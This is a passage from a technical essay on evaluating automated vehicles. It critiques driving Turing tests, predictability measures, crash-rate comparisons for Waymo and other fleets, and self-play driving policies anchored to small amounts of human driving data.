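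The same problem affects the results that Cascetta and colleagues describe as statistically equal to 50%. If a condition had 100 answers, anything from 40 to 60 correct would be compatible with guessing at the 95% level. Using fewer participants makes the test easier to pass, which is the wrong incentive for a safety test.

An equivalence test assumes that a meaningful difference exists unless the data rule it out. Before collecting data, the evaluator chooses a range of accuracy close enough to chance that the difference would not matter, such as 40% to 60%. Two one-sided tests then check whether the true accuracy is above the lower limit and below the upper one. At the usual 5% level, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the limits. For 25 correct answers out of 44, the interval runs from about 45% to 69%, so the system would not pass. The data are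 compatible both with guessing and with detection as good as in Munich.

If nobody could tell the drivers apart, a study would need about 214 independent judgements to have an 80% chance of passing with these limits. If each person made six judgements, with a correlation of 0.2 between them, the design effect would be 2, and the study would need about 428 judgements, or 72 people. Limits of 45% and 55% would require about four times as many.

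An evaluator should preferably apply the limits to the difference between the "human" response rates for the model and the real driver. Judges who always answer "human" would be right half the time and pass any test based on accuracy around 50%. Woo and Ahn rightly compare each model with the real human's 69%. Their optimised model was 5 percentage points above the human and their game-theory model 6 points below, and neither difference was significant. If all 368 judgements per driver are treated as independent, the 90% intervals for these differences are about −0.5 to 10.5 points for the optimised model and −11.7 to −0.3 for the game-theory model. Neither model would pass an equivalence test with limits of ±10 points, but both would pass with ±15.

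Bored judges would answer "human" equally often for every driver, and comparing response rates doesn't solve this problem. The study therefore also needs a driver that attentive people should detect. In Acerbo's study, this was the standard controller. Participants spotted it almost every time, so their difficulty with the learned controller was not due to inattention or a poor simulator.

### What a pass shows about safety

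A few minutes of normal driving provide almost no information about how often a vehicle crashes. In 15 minutes at 25 mph, a car covers just over six miles. At the Michigan rate of 3 crashes per million miles, a human driver would almost never crash in that distance. A vehicle that crashed a hundred times as often would still complete 99.8% of these rides without crashing. If 546 passengers each took one ride in that vehicle, an evaluator would expect about one crash.

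Judges can also take mistakes as signs of a human driver. Some of the pedestrians at the Nissan track thought a person was driving because the car had gone past the stop line, and one wrote "Poor driving". A developer could therefore raise a vehicle's score by making it stop less accurately. Woo and Ahn's rule-based model cut in only if the time to collision was longer than the manoeuvre would take, and observers judged it the least human of the four drivers. Woo and Ahn do not report how safely each model drove, but a developer who wanted a higher rating would have a reason to abandon that caution.

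Failing the test is equally weak evidence of danger. In the curtained-car study, passengers detected the machine, but the researchers found no difference in how safe or comfortable they felt with a human or a machine driving. Bazilinskyy and colleagues found a weak correlation (0.18) between how manual a car's driving seemed and how much pedestrians liked it. But with only 24 people, the 95% interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.54, so a moderate relation remains possible. The clearer result is that pedestrians disliked the sudden stop but disagreed about whether a human or a machine was responsible.

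Cascetta and colleagues nevertheless suggest that regulators could use the test to allow automated cars on the road as long as people cannot distinguish them from human-driven cars in recurrent driving conditions. They reason that other drivers will not overreact to a car that seems human-driven, and that its passengers will not feel uneasy. Bazilinskyy and colleagues describe a related concern, that pedestrians who recognise an automated car may step in front of it because they expect it to stop. A car that pedestrians could not recognise as automated would avoid this problem.

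The Italian experiment tested passengers, but the argument depends largely on drivers and pedestrians outside the car. They see different cues, so a car that feels human to its passengers may look odd to them. The cars also had human supervisors, so the results are weak evidence of how the software would perform alone. The experiment covered recurrent conditions, which leave out the rare emergencies in which many serious crashes happen. The cars also did not fully meet the proposed standard, because passengers recognised the software in some fast and congested conditions.

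Whether a car passes a driving Turing test also depends on who or what judges it. *Are you a robot?* (Maresca et al., 2024) describes a model trained to recognise automated cars from their behaviour, using simulated drives by licensed drivers and by an automated agent. ICREA, a Catalan research institution, reports that the model was about 80% accurate from video and 93% accurate with additional data on the car's state. A car could therefore pass with human judges while differing from human drivers in ways a machine can measure.

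Cascetta and colleagues add the condition that safety must be guaranteed. This answers the most obvious objection, but it means that regulators would need separate evidence of safety, with the Turing test as an additional requirement. The test could exclude a car that people recognise as automated because it leaves longer gaps or never speeds. If the concern is that people react badly to automated cars, regulators could measure those reactions directly and would not need to exclude a recognisable car that people respond to safely.

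Ratings of safety and predictability address interaction safety more directly than a judgement about who is driving. In Munich, participants rated the model as less predictable than the human in all three situations, and as less safe when merging and swapping lanes. These ratings are still impressions, and a predictability rating does not measure how accurately people anticipate a car's next move.

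An evaluator can use participants' spoken comments to find moments in the recordings to examine. Sixteen of Tang and colleagues' participants said that the model cut them off sharply while changing lanes, and eight said that it ignored their turn signal. The simulator had not transmitted turn signals to the model, so the second complaint points to a flaw in the experiment as well as a possible source of conflict. For the sharp cut-ins, an evaluator could compare the lowest time to collision in each encounter with the human confederate's. If the model's times were shorter, participants would have noticed a real loss of safety margin, but if the times were similar, the model's manoeuvre may only have looked more abrupt.

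## Measuring how well other people predict the vehicle

Tang and colleagues asked participants to rate how predictable a car was. An evaluator can measure predictability more directly by comparing what people expect a vehicle to do with what it then does.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* defines predictability as how well other road users can anticipate a vehicle's behaviour from its motion, its signals and the scene before they have to commit to a response. The definition does not require the vehicle to drive like an average person. A pedestrian who walks at 1.2 metres per second needs 5.8 seconds to cross a seven-metre street, so if a car is approaching at 25 mph, the pedestrian has to decide whether to cross while it is still 65 metres away. Clear braking at 20 metres comes too late to inform that decision.

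### Human-like, predictable and legible motion

In 2013 the roboticist Anca Dragan and colleagues distinguished predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what observers expect when they already know the robot's goal. It is legible if observers who don't know the goal can work it out quickly and correctly. A robot arm that reaches straight for the left of two cups moves predictably. If it first swings out to the left, its path is longer and less predictable, but observers can tell sooner which cup it will pick up.

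Braking early for a pedestrian works like the swing to the left. Suppose half of the drivers approaching a crossing stop for a waiting pedestrian. At 65 metres, 5% of the drivers who will stop are already braking, and 0.5% of those who won't are slowing for some other reason.

| What the car does at 65 metres | Share of all cars | Chance that it will stop |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 2.75% | 91% |
| Holds its speed | 97.25% | 49% |

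An automated vehicle that always brakes at 65 metres when it intends to stop would get a lower realism score, because only one in twenty stopping drivers does the same. Yet a pedestrian who sees it brake can be fairly sure that it will stop. A car that holds its speed is behaving normally, but the pedestrian learns nothing from this about whether it will stop.

The driver behind may not see the pedestrian and may be baffled by the same braking. Liu and colleagues warn that a vehicle may be rear-ended if it brakes harder or earlier than surrounding drivers expect. The driving system they tested in simulation passed its cut-in test without a collision, but they judged that it over-reacted in 81% of cases. *The Missing Link in Automated Vehicle Safety* adds that braking much earlier or later than people do may leave drivers in "dilemma zones", where they can neither stop safely nor continue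 through the intersection.

Evaluators therefore have to measure predictability separately for each kind of observer. The needs of pedestrians and following drivers do not always conflict. A car travelling at 25 mph can stop over 60 metres by braking at about 1 metre per second squared. This braking starts early enough to inform the pedestrian and is gentle enough for most following drivers.

### Forecasts from a paused clip

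In the simplest test, people watch a video from another road user's position, paused before the vehicle acts, and predict what will happen next. Participants can spread 100 points over a few options, such as stopping, continuing and turning. The evaluator can score these forecasts like a simulator's, by the average logarithm of the probability participants gave to what the vehicle did. The comparison clips should show human drivers in the same scenes.

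Participants can predict a vehicle's behaviour accurately without using its motion. If an automated vehicle yields in 90% of encounters, participants who always answer "it will stop" are right 90% of the time without looking at it. A second group should therefore see clips that end before the vehicle shows whether it will yield. If 70% of that group answer correctly, compared with 85% of those who see the vehicle at 65 metres, its motion has added 15 percentage points to accuracy.

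A pedestrian who wrongly expects a car to continue loses a few seconds, while one who wrongly expects it to stop may step in front of it. The evaluator should report these two errors separately, because overall accuracy could improve while the dangerous error became more common.

Pausing at several distances shows when people first recognise what the vehicle will do. The evaluator can then compare that moment with the moment when they have to decide. Participants in such a study have nothing else to look at and know a question is coming, so they probably predict the vehicle better than people in the street do.

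### Surprise as improbability

Forecasting studies need new participants for each new set of clips. A learned model of traffic can stand in for them, using the measure of surprise with which Waymo's researchers timed an attentive driver's response. Here the evaluator applies it to the vehicle's own behaviour. In the notation of Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, with the time of the prediction written out, the formula is:

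S = −ln p(xₜ | what was observable at time t − h)

Here xₜ is the vehicle's position at time t, and h is the history window, the age of the prediction.

Suppose a car is travelling at a steady speed, and the model's prediction for one second later is a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 metres. If the car ends up d metres short of the expected position, its surprise exceeds the lowest possible value by:

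extra surprise = d² / (2σ²)

A car that brakes at 1 metre per second squared ends up 0.5 metres short, which gives an extra surprise of 0.5. A car that brakes a little over three times as hard, at 3.25 metres per second squared, ends up 1.63 metres short, and the extra surprise is more than ten times as large, at 5.3.

The raw value of S is harder to interpret because the model predicts a continuous position. A car exactly at the position the model predicted has a surprise of 0.23 when σ is 0.5 metres and −1.38 when σ is 0.1 metres. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues propose new measures for continuous predictions. One of them, Antithesis, compares an older and a newer prediction about the same moment and rises only when something that had seemed unlikely becomes more likely.

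They tried their measures on two recorded events, a sudden cut-in and a car that stopped abruptly during a right turn and forced the driver behind to react. Longer history windows gave higher and earlier peaks in Antithesis, so an evaluator should fix the window length h before comparing vehicles. Because they chose both events for their surprising manoeuvres, the examples show how the measures work but not how often the measures would flag ordinary driving, or whether the drivers who had to react felt surprised.

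A more basic problem is that the model learns what to expect from recorded traffic. In the pedestrian example, early braking gives the pedestrian the most information, but it has a surprise of −ln 0.0275, or 3.6, compared with only 0.03 for holding speed. When the model is trained only on human drivers, a surprise score is close to a realism score, and both penalise behaviour that is unusual but clear.

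The framework in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* avoids this by using two models of the observer, one for the probability of each future movement and one for the probability of each goal the vehicle might have. For early braking, the first would give the surprise of 3.6 and the second the 91% chance of stopping. Both models still need checking against forecasts from real people, who may see less than the vehicle's sensors and may have learned that automated vehicles behave differently.

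### Following a machine-like car

Drivers also reveal their expectations by how they respond. When the lead car brakes, researchers can measure how soon and how hard the following driver brakes, and how low the time to collision gets. A driver who anticipated the stop should brake early and gently.

*Preventing Crashes in Mixed Traffic with Automated and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Sharma, Talebpour and colleagues, 2020) compared two kinds of lead car in a driving simulator. Forty-eight people each followed one of them through eight intersections with stop signs. For 24 participants, the lead car was machine-like, accelerating slowly to 30 mph and stopping at a constant deceleration of 1, 2.25, 2.75 or 3.25 metres per second squared. For the other 24, it repeated the recorded speeds of four experienced drivers on the same road. The participants' only instruction was to stay behind the lead car.

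Overall, the participants' braking differed significantly from the machine-like car's (p = 0.04) but not from the human-modelled car's (p = 0.85). Sharma and colleagues interpret the difference from the machine-like car as a mismatch that could lead to rear-end near-crashes.

The evidence for that is weak. When they compared braking at each of the four machine-like stops separately, they found no significant difference at any of them. The overall test implies a difference of about 0.6 metres per second squared, but the averages for the separate stops differ by no more than about 0.04, so the two analyses cannot be measuring the same thing. Showing that the two groups differ would also require a direct comparison, not just a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other.

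Similar braking also does not show that a follower predicted the stop. A driver who predicts it may slow down earlier and more gently than the lead car, which would count as a mismatch. Response time would have been a better measure, but the simulator recorded data only once a second, too infrequently to detect differences of a few tenths of a second.

Participants stayed an average of 24.6 metres behind the machine-like car and 46.1 metres behind the human-modelled one. Shorter gaps leave less room for error, but the difference may have had little to do with braking. The machine-like car was easy to keep up with because it took 27 seconds to reach 30 mph, while the recorded drivers sometimes accelerated at 2 to 3 metres per second squared. The lowest recorded gap was negative in both groups, which would mean the cars overlapped, but Sharma and colleagues do not say how many collisions there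 were. All participants were aged 18 to 30 and drove at a desk with a games-console steering wheel, no mirrors and no sound.

*Toward Human-Centered Design of Automated Vehicles* reports an earlier field experiment in which people also followed an automated car more closely and felt more comfortable behind it, without knowing whether a human was driving. Because trust can lead people to follow more closely, an evaluator should report following distance alongside response time.

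The same paper compares the braking of automated vehicles with 213 stops by eight student drivers on a test track and finds systematic differences. It proposes a more human-like way of braking to prevent rear-end crashes. But the differences do not establish that the way automated vehicles brake causes crashes, so the next step is to examine crash records.

### Early struck-from-behind crashes

If following drivers misjudge automated vehicles, they should rear-end them unusually often. Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, checked this using reports from companies testing automated vehicles in California between 2014 and March 2020. He compared these with SHRP2's recordings of everyday human driving, weighting the SHRP2 results by age to represent the country's drivers.

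| Vehicles | Struck-from-behind crashes per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All automated vehicles | 17.2 | 14.2–20.7 |
| Cruise, mostly central San Francisco | 43.6 | 33.5–56.0 |
| Waymo, mostly suburban Mountain View | 10.4 | 7.5–14.0 |
| Human drivers, all roads | 3.6 | 3.0–4.3 |
| Human drivers, urban areas | 6.6 | 2.0–16.0 |
| Human drivers, business and industrial areas | 7.6 | 6.1–9.4 |

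The automated rate is nearly five times the human rate for all roads but a little over twice the human rate for business and industrial areas, so location explains much of the gap. Waymo's rate is 37% above the human rate for those areas, which could be due to chance. Cruise's rate is far above the urban rate, but Cruise drove in San Francisco, one of the densest American cities, and Goodall had no human data from comparable streets.

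Reporting rules explain less of this gap than of the gaps in earlier studies. California required companies to report every crash, even those without damage, and some earlier studies compared these reports with police records, which leave out most minor crashes. SHRP2 includes minor crashes too, but its researchers found them through motion sensors or when a driver pressed a button, so they may have missed light touches that a company would have had to report.

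These were also test fleets with people behind the wheel. Goodall counted 122 struck-from-behind crashes as automated, but in 18 of them the car was switching to manual control just before impact. Leaving those out lowers the rate to 14.5 per million miles, still well above any of the human averages.

Goodall then separated the crashes by whether the vehicle was moving when the other car hit it. For moving vehicles, the automated rate was 8.4 per million miles, close to the human rate of 6.5 in business and industrial areas. For stopped vehicles, the automated rate was 8.9 and the human rate was 1.8. He concludes that if the vehicles' behaviour contributes to these crashes, the cause is more likely to be where and when they stop, such as making a full stop before turning right on red, than how hard they brake.

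That conclusion is less secure than the rates, because a vehicle can brake abruptly and still be stationary when it is hit. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 mph, 15 metres apart. The first brakes at 6 metres per second squared and stops after 2.2 seconds. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, that car hits the first after 2.5 seconds, at about 14 mph. The report would list the first car as stopped, although its braking led to the crash. Rates per mile also don't account for how often a vehicle stops, and cars in dense traffic stop more often per mile.

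### Driverless fleets since 2021

The more recent data, mainly from vehicles without a human driver, look quite different. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) studied about 50 million driverless miles that Waymo's vehicles covered between 2021 and 2024. To make the crashes comparable with police records, they read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash. In two-vehicle crashes, other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 0.26 times per million miles, compared with 0.43 for human-driven cars in the same areas.

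That is 40% lower, but it is based on only 13 crashes, and the 95% interval for the ratio, 0.35 to 1.03, just includes 1, or no difference. The rate is also not comparable with Goodall's 17.2, which includes the lightest contacts. Teoh and colleagues judged that about 80% of front-to-rear crashes across all companies were too minor to report. The newer figures therefore do not show that such crashes have become 66 times rarer, and minor ones may still be more common for automated vehicles than for human-driven ones.

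Waymo's vehicles ran into others only twice, which is 91% below the human rate. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, finds a similar imbalance among all companies that report driverless crashes to the federal regulator. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated vehicles struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal. Without the dominant operator, the ratio was about 14 to 100, though the interval is wide, from 0 to 45.

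Such a ratio cannot show whether automated vehicles are easy to predict, because it falls if they hit others less often but also if they brake unexpectedly and others hit them more often. Jang acknowledges this and reports that automated vehicles were stationary at impact in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven vehicles. He takes this as a sign that abrupt braking is not distorting the result. But as the two-car example shows, whether a vehicle was stationary at impact is weak evidence of how hard it braked.

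Jang's figures weaken Goodall's argument about stopping. Among automated vehicles hit by another car, the share that were stopped is almost the same in both studies, at 51% and 52%. For human-driven vehicles, it is 18% in SHRP2 and 65% in Jang's police-reported crashes. Part of this difference may come from crash severity or from how each database defines a stopped vehicle. Still, only the comparison with SHRP2 makes automated vehicles seem unusually likely to be stopped when another car hits them.

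The largest set of figures comes from Waymo itself and covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company reports 88 rear-end crashes with an injury, 48% fewer than the 169 it would expect from human drivers. It also reports 34 rear-end crashes in which an airbag deployed, 41% fewer than the expected 57. Rear-end crashes still make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the human ones, because the reduction in injury crashes of all types was larger, at 82%.

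Waymo does not separate the crashes in which its car hit another from those in which another car hit it, and only the second kind bears on whether following drivers can predict the vehicle. Their number can be roughly estimated. A two-vehicle rear-end crash has one striking car and one struck car, so human drivers would be struck in about half of the 169 expected crashes, or 85. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo's cars were struck in 13 of 15 such crashes. The same share of Waymo's 88 crashes is about 76, only 10% below the human figure. For airbag crashes, the estimates are 29.5 for Waymo and 28.5 for human drivers, which is no reduction.

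Most of Waymo's improvement in rear-end crashes may therefore come from not hitting the car ahead. The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. This is reasonable because Waymo must report all of its own. Without this adjustment, human drivers would be expected to have about 57 injury crashes in which they were struck from behind, and Waymo's cars would have had a third more.

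The early excess has thus largely disappeared from Waymo's more serious crashes, but there is no firm evidence that other drivers predict Waymo's cars better than they predict people. Only Waymo has published enough mileage to check, so mileage from other operators is needed to show whether this holds more widely. Crash counts also leave out hard braking that does not end in a collision. *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) reports injuries to the companies' own test drivers in hard-braking events.

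To find out whether unexpected braking contributes to rear-end crashes, an evaluator would need the vehicle's speed in the seconds before each impact and its distance from the car behind. The evaluator could then show recordings of the same approaches, paused before the braking begins, to people who have not seen the outcome. If they predict the braking as often as they do for human drivers, the cause is more likely to be an inattentive driver behind or a short gap.

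## Separating useful human habits from human errors

Drivers commonly wait for oncoming traffic before turning left, and they also commonly roll through stop signs at empty intersections. A vehicle that copies either habit gets a higher realism score, and a passenger may take either as a sign that a person is driving. An evaluator who wants the vehicle to wait for traffic but not roll through stop signs has to judge each habit separately.

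### Sorting and counting

The evaluator first lists the behaviours in which the vehicle resembles people, such as how often it yields, which gaps it accepts, how fast it drives and where it sits in its lane. Four questions then sort them, in this order:

1. Does the behaviour break a traffic rule? If so, it is a violation.
2. Does it come from missing or misjudging something, such as the speed of an oncoming car? If so, it is a mistake.
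3. Would a different behaviour surprise, delay or endanger other road users? If so, it is a convention.
4. If every answer is no, it is harmless style.

| Class | Example | Opportunity | Target for the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | Rolling through a stop sign | Each stop sign | Zero, apart from stated exceptions |
| Mistake | Turning into a gap that is too short | Each gap that is too short | As far below the human rate as possible |
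| Convention | Yielding to traffic with priority | Each meeting with such traffic | At least the rate of careful drivers |
| Style | Driving slightly left of the lane's centre | Each stretch of open lane | None |

These targets are for the vehicle, not for simulated traffic, where errors should occur as often as real ones.

Some behaviours are both violations and useful conventions. Where everyone drives 5 mph over the limit, for example, keeping pace breaks the law, but the drivers behind rely on it. The evaluator should record both classifications and have someone decide which matters more on that road, because otherwise the choice will default to the average of the training data.

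Counts per mile can mislead. Suppose a vehicle rolls through 30 stop signs in 1,000 miles and human drivers roll through 20. The vehicle looks worse, but if it passed 600 stop signs and the people passed only 40, it rolled through 5% of them and the people through 50%. The evaluator should therefore divide by opportunities:

relative rate = (vehicle's events / vehicle's opportunities) / (human events / human opportunities)

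Here the relative rate is 0.1. Evaluators must define an opportunity by the situation, not by the vehicle's actions, or a vehicle could improve its record by never attempting the manoeuvre. Splitting opportunities by circumstance also helps, since rolling through an empty intersection and rolling in front of a cyclist carry different risks. If an event never occurs in n independent opportunities, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, so an evaluator needs about 300 encounters without a failure to yield to show that the vehicle's failure rate is below 1%.

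### Which conventions appear without human data

Self-play shows which habits a policy can discover for itself. In the largest published example, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used GIGAFLOW, a simulator built at Apple, to train a policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving without any human trajectories. The policy learned to merge in turn, cross busy intersections and turn left through oncoming traffic. Its realism score was 0.62.

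The developers still used human knowledge to design the reward. Besides reaching a goal and avoiding collisions, it favoured staying centred and aligned in the lane, and it penalised running red lights or stop signs and accelerating too sharply. The developers varied the weights from one simulated driver to the next, so each copy of the policy had to cope with cautious drivers, drivers who ran lights and a few who drove against the traffic.

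With the weights set for safety, the simulated drivers averaged more than 3 million kilometres between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compared this with one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for American drivers. But every simulated driver was a copy of the same policy with the same priorities, so the figure shows how safely the policy drives among copies of itself. A test on Waymo's recorded scenes, with IDM cars as traffic, is better evidence of how it drives among other drivers. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and its developers judged five of them to be both avoidable and the policy's fault.

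Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the policy in a real car. They trained with far less simulated driving than GIGAFLOW and gave no penalty for ignoring a stop line, because their map did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs. They then built situations that each offered one opportunity to follow a convention:

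| Opportunity | Number | What the policy did |
|---|---|---|
| A turn that requires a lane change first | 128 | Turned from the correct lane in all but one |
| A side road with a stop line meets a main road | 63 | The car on the side road yielded in 41% |
| A pedestrian waits at a crossing | 64 | Stopped in 39% |
| A pedestrian is already crossing | 64 | Stopped in 14%, passed behind in 71%, passed in front in 15% |

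The most instructive result concerns stop lines. The cars were on a collision course in all 63 situations, yet none collided, so the policy would have scored perfectly on a collision count. But in 59% of cases the car on the main road gave way, where a human driver would expect the other car to wait. When Sisask and colleagues hid the stop lines from the policy, its yielding changed in only one situation. The copies of the policy had a working way to decide who goes first, but it hardly depended on the stop lines.

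Turning from the correct lane doesn't require such an expectation, since the road layout already makes the wrong lane awkward. Conventions that depend on a painted line or a sign seem to need either a reward or human examples. Sisask and colleagues did not measure how Tartu's drivers behave in the same places, so their counts cannot show how human the policy is. If local drivers stop for 40% of waiting pedestrians, the policy, at 39%, would nearly match them but still fail to stop for most pedestrians.

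### Thirty minutes of human driving

In June 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues tested how much human data self-play needs in order to learn such conventions. Their method, spiced self-play, has two stages.

They first train a small network to imitate human driving in 200 scenes of nine seconds each, or 30 minutes in total. This network, the anchor, assigns a probability to each movement a person might make in a given situation. The examples come only from the Waymo car that recorded each scene, driven by an expert. Using a trained professional as the human reference, rather than the average motorist, should keep some errors out from the start.

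In the second stage, a new policy learns from 20 billion steps of self-play, equal to about 63 years of driving. It uses the simple self-play reward described earlier, in which arriving earns one point. Training minimises:

L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ · E[ D_KL(τ ‖ π) ]

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, and L_PPO is the loss of proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The second term is a penalty for driving unlike the anchor, averaged over the situations the policy gets into. λ sets its strength, at 0.075. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the anchor's probabilities τ and the policy's probabilities π for each action a:

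D_KL(τ ‖ π) = Σₐ τ(a) · ln[τ(a)/π(a)]

The penalty preserves common human habits much more strongly than rare mistakes, as a simplified case with two actions shows. At the gap where 70% of people wait and 30% go, a policy that waits only 5% of the time has a divergence of 1.50. If people make a mistake 1% of the time, a policy that makes it only 0.01% of the time has a divergence of 0.036. The penalty for abandoning the common habit is therefore about 40 times as large as the penalty for abandoning the rare mistake. If the mistake also leads to simulated crashes, the reward strongly discourages it. The actual policy chooses a small movement every tenth of a second, so these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

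Cornelisse and colleagues tested each policy among copies of itself, in log replay and among IDM cars. They used pure self-play and the imitation-trained SMART as comparisons. The collision rates below come from 10,000 scenes not used to train any of the policies.

| Policy | Human data | Realism score | At-fault collisions, replay | All collisions, replay | Collisions among its own copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
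| Pure self-play | None | 0.680 | 2.1% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.725 | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 0.755 | 1.6% | 4.4% | 6.1% |

The anchor cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and the policy with the highest realism score had more than twice as many as the anchored policy. But the anchored policy left the road in 1.4% of runs, compared with 0.6% for pure self-play, so the share of runs that reached the destination without a collision or road departure hardly changed, at 96.8% against 96.7%.

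An anchor based on only ten minutes of driving led to more collisions overall than no anchor (3.9% against 2.7%). Increasing the data from 30 minutes to 30 hours left the at-fault rate between 0.6% and 0.8% and did not raise the realism score.

### Less severe collisions

Collisions could become less frequent but more severe, so Cornelisse and colleagues also estimated the delta-v of each at-fault collision. Delta-v is the sudden change in a vehicle's velocity on impact, and is a common proxy for the risk of injury. Under their formula, when two cars of equal mass collide, each car's delta-v is 0.55 times the closing speed. Serious injury becomes much more likely above a delta-v of 15 mph, which corresponds to a closing speed of about 27 mph for such cars.

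In pure self-play, 23.3% of the collisions exceeded that threshold, compared with 2.0% for the anchored policy. The highest delta-v fell from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second. The paper lists 213 collisions for pure self-play and 62 for the anchored policy, but its percentages fit neither total. They fit totals of 86 (or 172) and 51, so the 2.0% is probably a single collision. Even so, the difference between 20 in 86 and 1 in 51 is too large to put down to chance.

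The averages are less reliable. Cornelisse and colleagues report a mean of 2.10 metres per second for pure self-play and 1.78 with the anchor, but the published shares above 1, 5 and 15 mph imply a mean of at least 2.56 for pure self-play. The anchored policy's advantage is therefore probably larger than the reported means suggest.

### Why the most human-like policy was not the safest

A policy trained by pure self-play drives too fast. Its runs lasted 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 for the anchored policy. Much of this speed comes from the training method, which discounts future reward by 1% at each step. Arriving after 38 steps earns 0.99³⁸, or 0.68 points, while arriving after 64 steps earns 0.53, so the faster policy gets almost 30% more reward as long as it doesn't crash. People want to arrive on time but seldom as early as physically possible, and the anchor passes this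 preference on to the policy. Cornelisse and colleagues also observed that the anchored policy kept longer gaps, cut in less and yielded more at intersections.

Pace and gaps count as conventions under the sorting procedure because others rely on them to judge when to go. But the study cannot separate the benefit of human conventions from the benefit of slowing down. Pure self-play with a penalty for speed or hard acceleration, of the kind GIGAFLOW used, would be a useful comparison. If that produced equally few collisions, the 30 minutes of human data would mainly be a convenient way to set the pace.

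SMART has the opposite weakness. It moves much as people do and so gets a high realism score, but its training rewards it for staying close to recordings and never for avoiding a crash. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also notes that such policies are brittle outside ordinary driving. Half an hour of imitation gave the anchor little competence. When it drove alone among replayed traffic, only 37% of its runs ended well, compared with 97% for the policy trained with it. That policy got its manner of driving from human data, but learned most of its skill from the consequences of 20 billion simulated steps.

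### What replayed traffic cannot settle

As in the planner experiments, replay favours a policy that keeps to the recorded driver's timing. The anchored policy stayed within 5.9 metres of the recorded position on average, compared with 14.1 metres for pure self-play. Part of the anchored policy's advantage may therefore have little to do with safety.

A collision counts as the policy's fault only if the other vehicle is ahead of it and the policy is moving towards that vehicle, so a policy that cuts in sharply and gets hit from behind is not at fault. Subtracting the at-fault collisions from the total leaves collisions in 0.6% of runs for pure self-play and 1.3% for the anchored policy. Some of these probably happened because replayed cars could not react, and others may have been caused by bad cut-ins, but the rates alone do not show how many of each there are.

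Cornelisse and colleagues repeated the test on the 200 scenes, from a pool of 10,000, in which the recorded car's path crossed other paths most often. They ran each scene ten times:

| Policy | At-fault collisions, replay | At-fault collisions, IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Pure self-play | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Anchor from 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Anchor from 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Anchor from 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |
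| Imitation (SMART) | 2.7% | Not reported |

The anchored policy's lead over imitation almost disappears in these scenes (2.6% against 2.7%), although the paper's main text describes the margins as unchanged. In traffic that can brake, the advantage of a 30-minute anchor over pure self-play also shrinks, from 2.3 percentage points to 1.0, a difference that could be due to chance. Only the 30-hour anchor is clearly better than pure self-play there. The evidence that half an hour of human driving is enough therefore comes mainly from easier scenes and from traffic that cannot react.

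IDM cars are not people either, and Cornelisse and colleagues leave open whether any of these results would carry over to the road.

### Anchoring to a large model

Chang and colleagues used the same idea in SPACeR but anchored the self-play policy to a much larger model, a version of SMART trained on Waymo's recordings. The large model takes the whole scene as input and gives a probability for every movement of every road user. The self-play policy takes only its surroundings as input, has about 65,000 parameters and runs roughly ten times as fast.

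| Policy | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Pure self-play | 0.710 |
| Self-play anchored to a small imitation model | 0.716 |
| SPACeR | 0.741 |
| SMART | 0.720 |
| CAT-K | 0.766 |

SPACeR shows a pattern similar to that of spiced self-play. CAT-K, the imitation model that served as the anchor, has the highest realism score, but Chang and colleagues report that SPACeR collides and leaves the road less often. They also measured the KL divergence in the other direction, from the policy to the anchor, which penalizes the policy even less for dropping rare human errors. In the earlier example, the penalty for dropping the 1% mistake falls from 0.036 to 0.009.

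Chang and colleagues also tried a simpler incentive, a reward for each movement to which the large model assigned a high probability. Without the KL penalty, this reward gave a realism score of 0.69, slightly below the 0.70 of self-play with no human signal. The policy learned to repeat the most typical movement and lost its variety.

Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that the quality of the anchor limits such a policy, because more data did not raise their realism score. But Chang and colleagues found that a poor anchor, with a realism score of 0.64, produced a policy that scored 0.73, about the same as the policies from their better anchors. In Chang and colleagues' main tests, pedestrians and cyclists repeated their recorded movements during training, so the policy also encountered human behaviour outside the anchor. Cornelisse and colleagues object that this makes it impossible to say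 how much the anchor contributed.

An anchor from one place can also help in another. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* adapted a policy trained on drivers in Boston to Singapore, where traffic keeps left, through anchored self-play on Singapore's map. The share of runs that reached their destination rose from 42% to over 90%, and realism rose from 0.679 to about 0.765. Much of what differs between the cities is evidently in the map, but the map doesn't show how often Singapore's drivers let someone merge, so an evaluator should still take the human rates from local traffic.

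### Rolling stops

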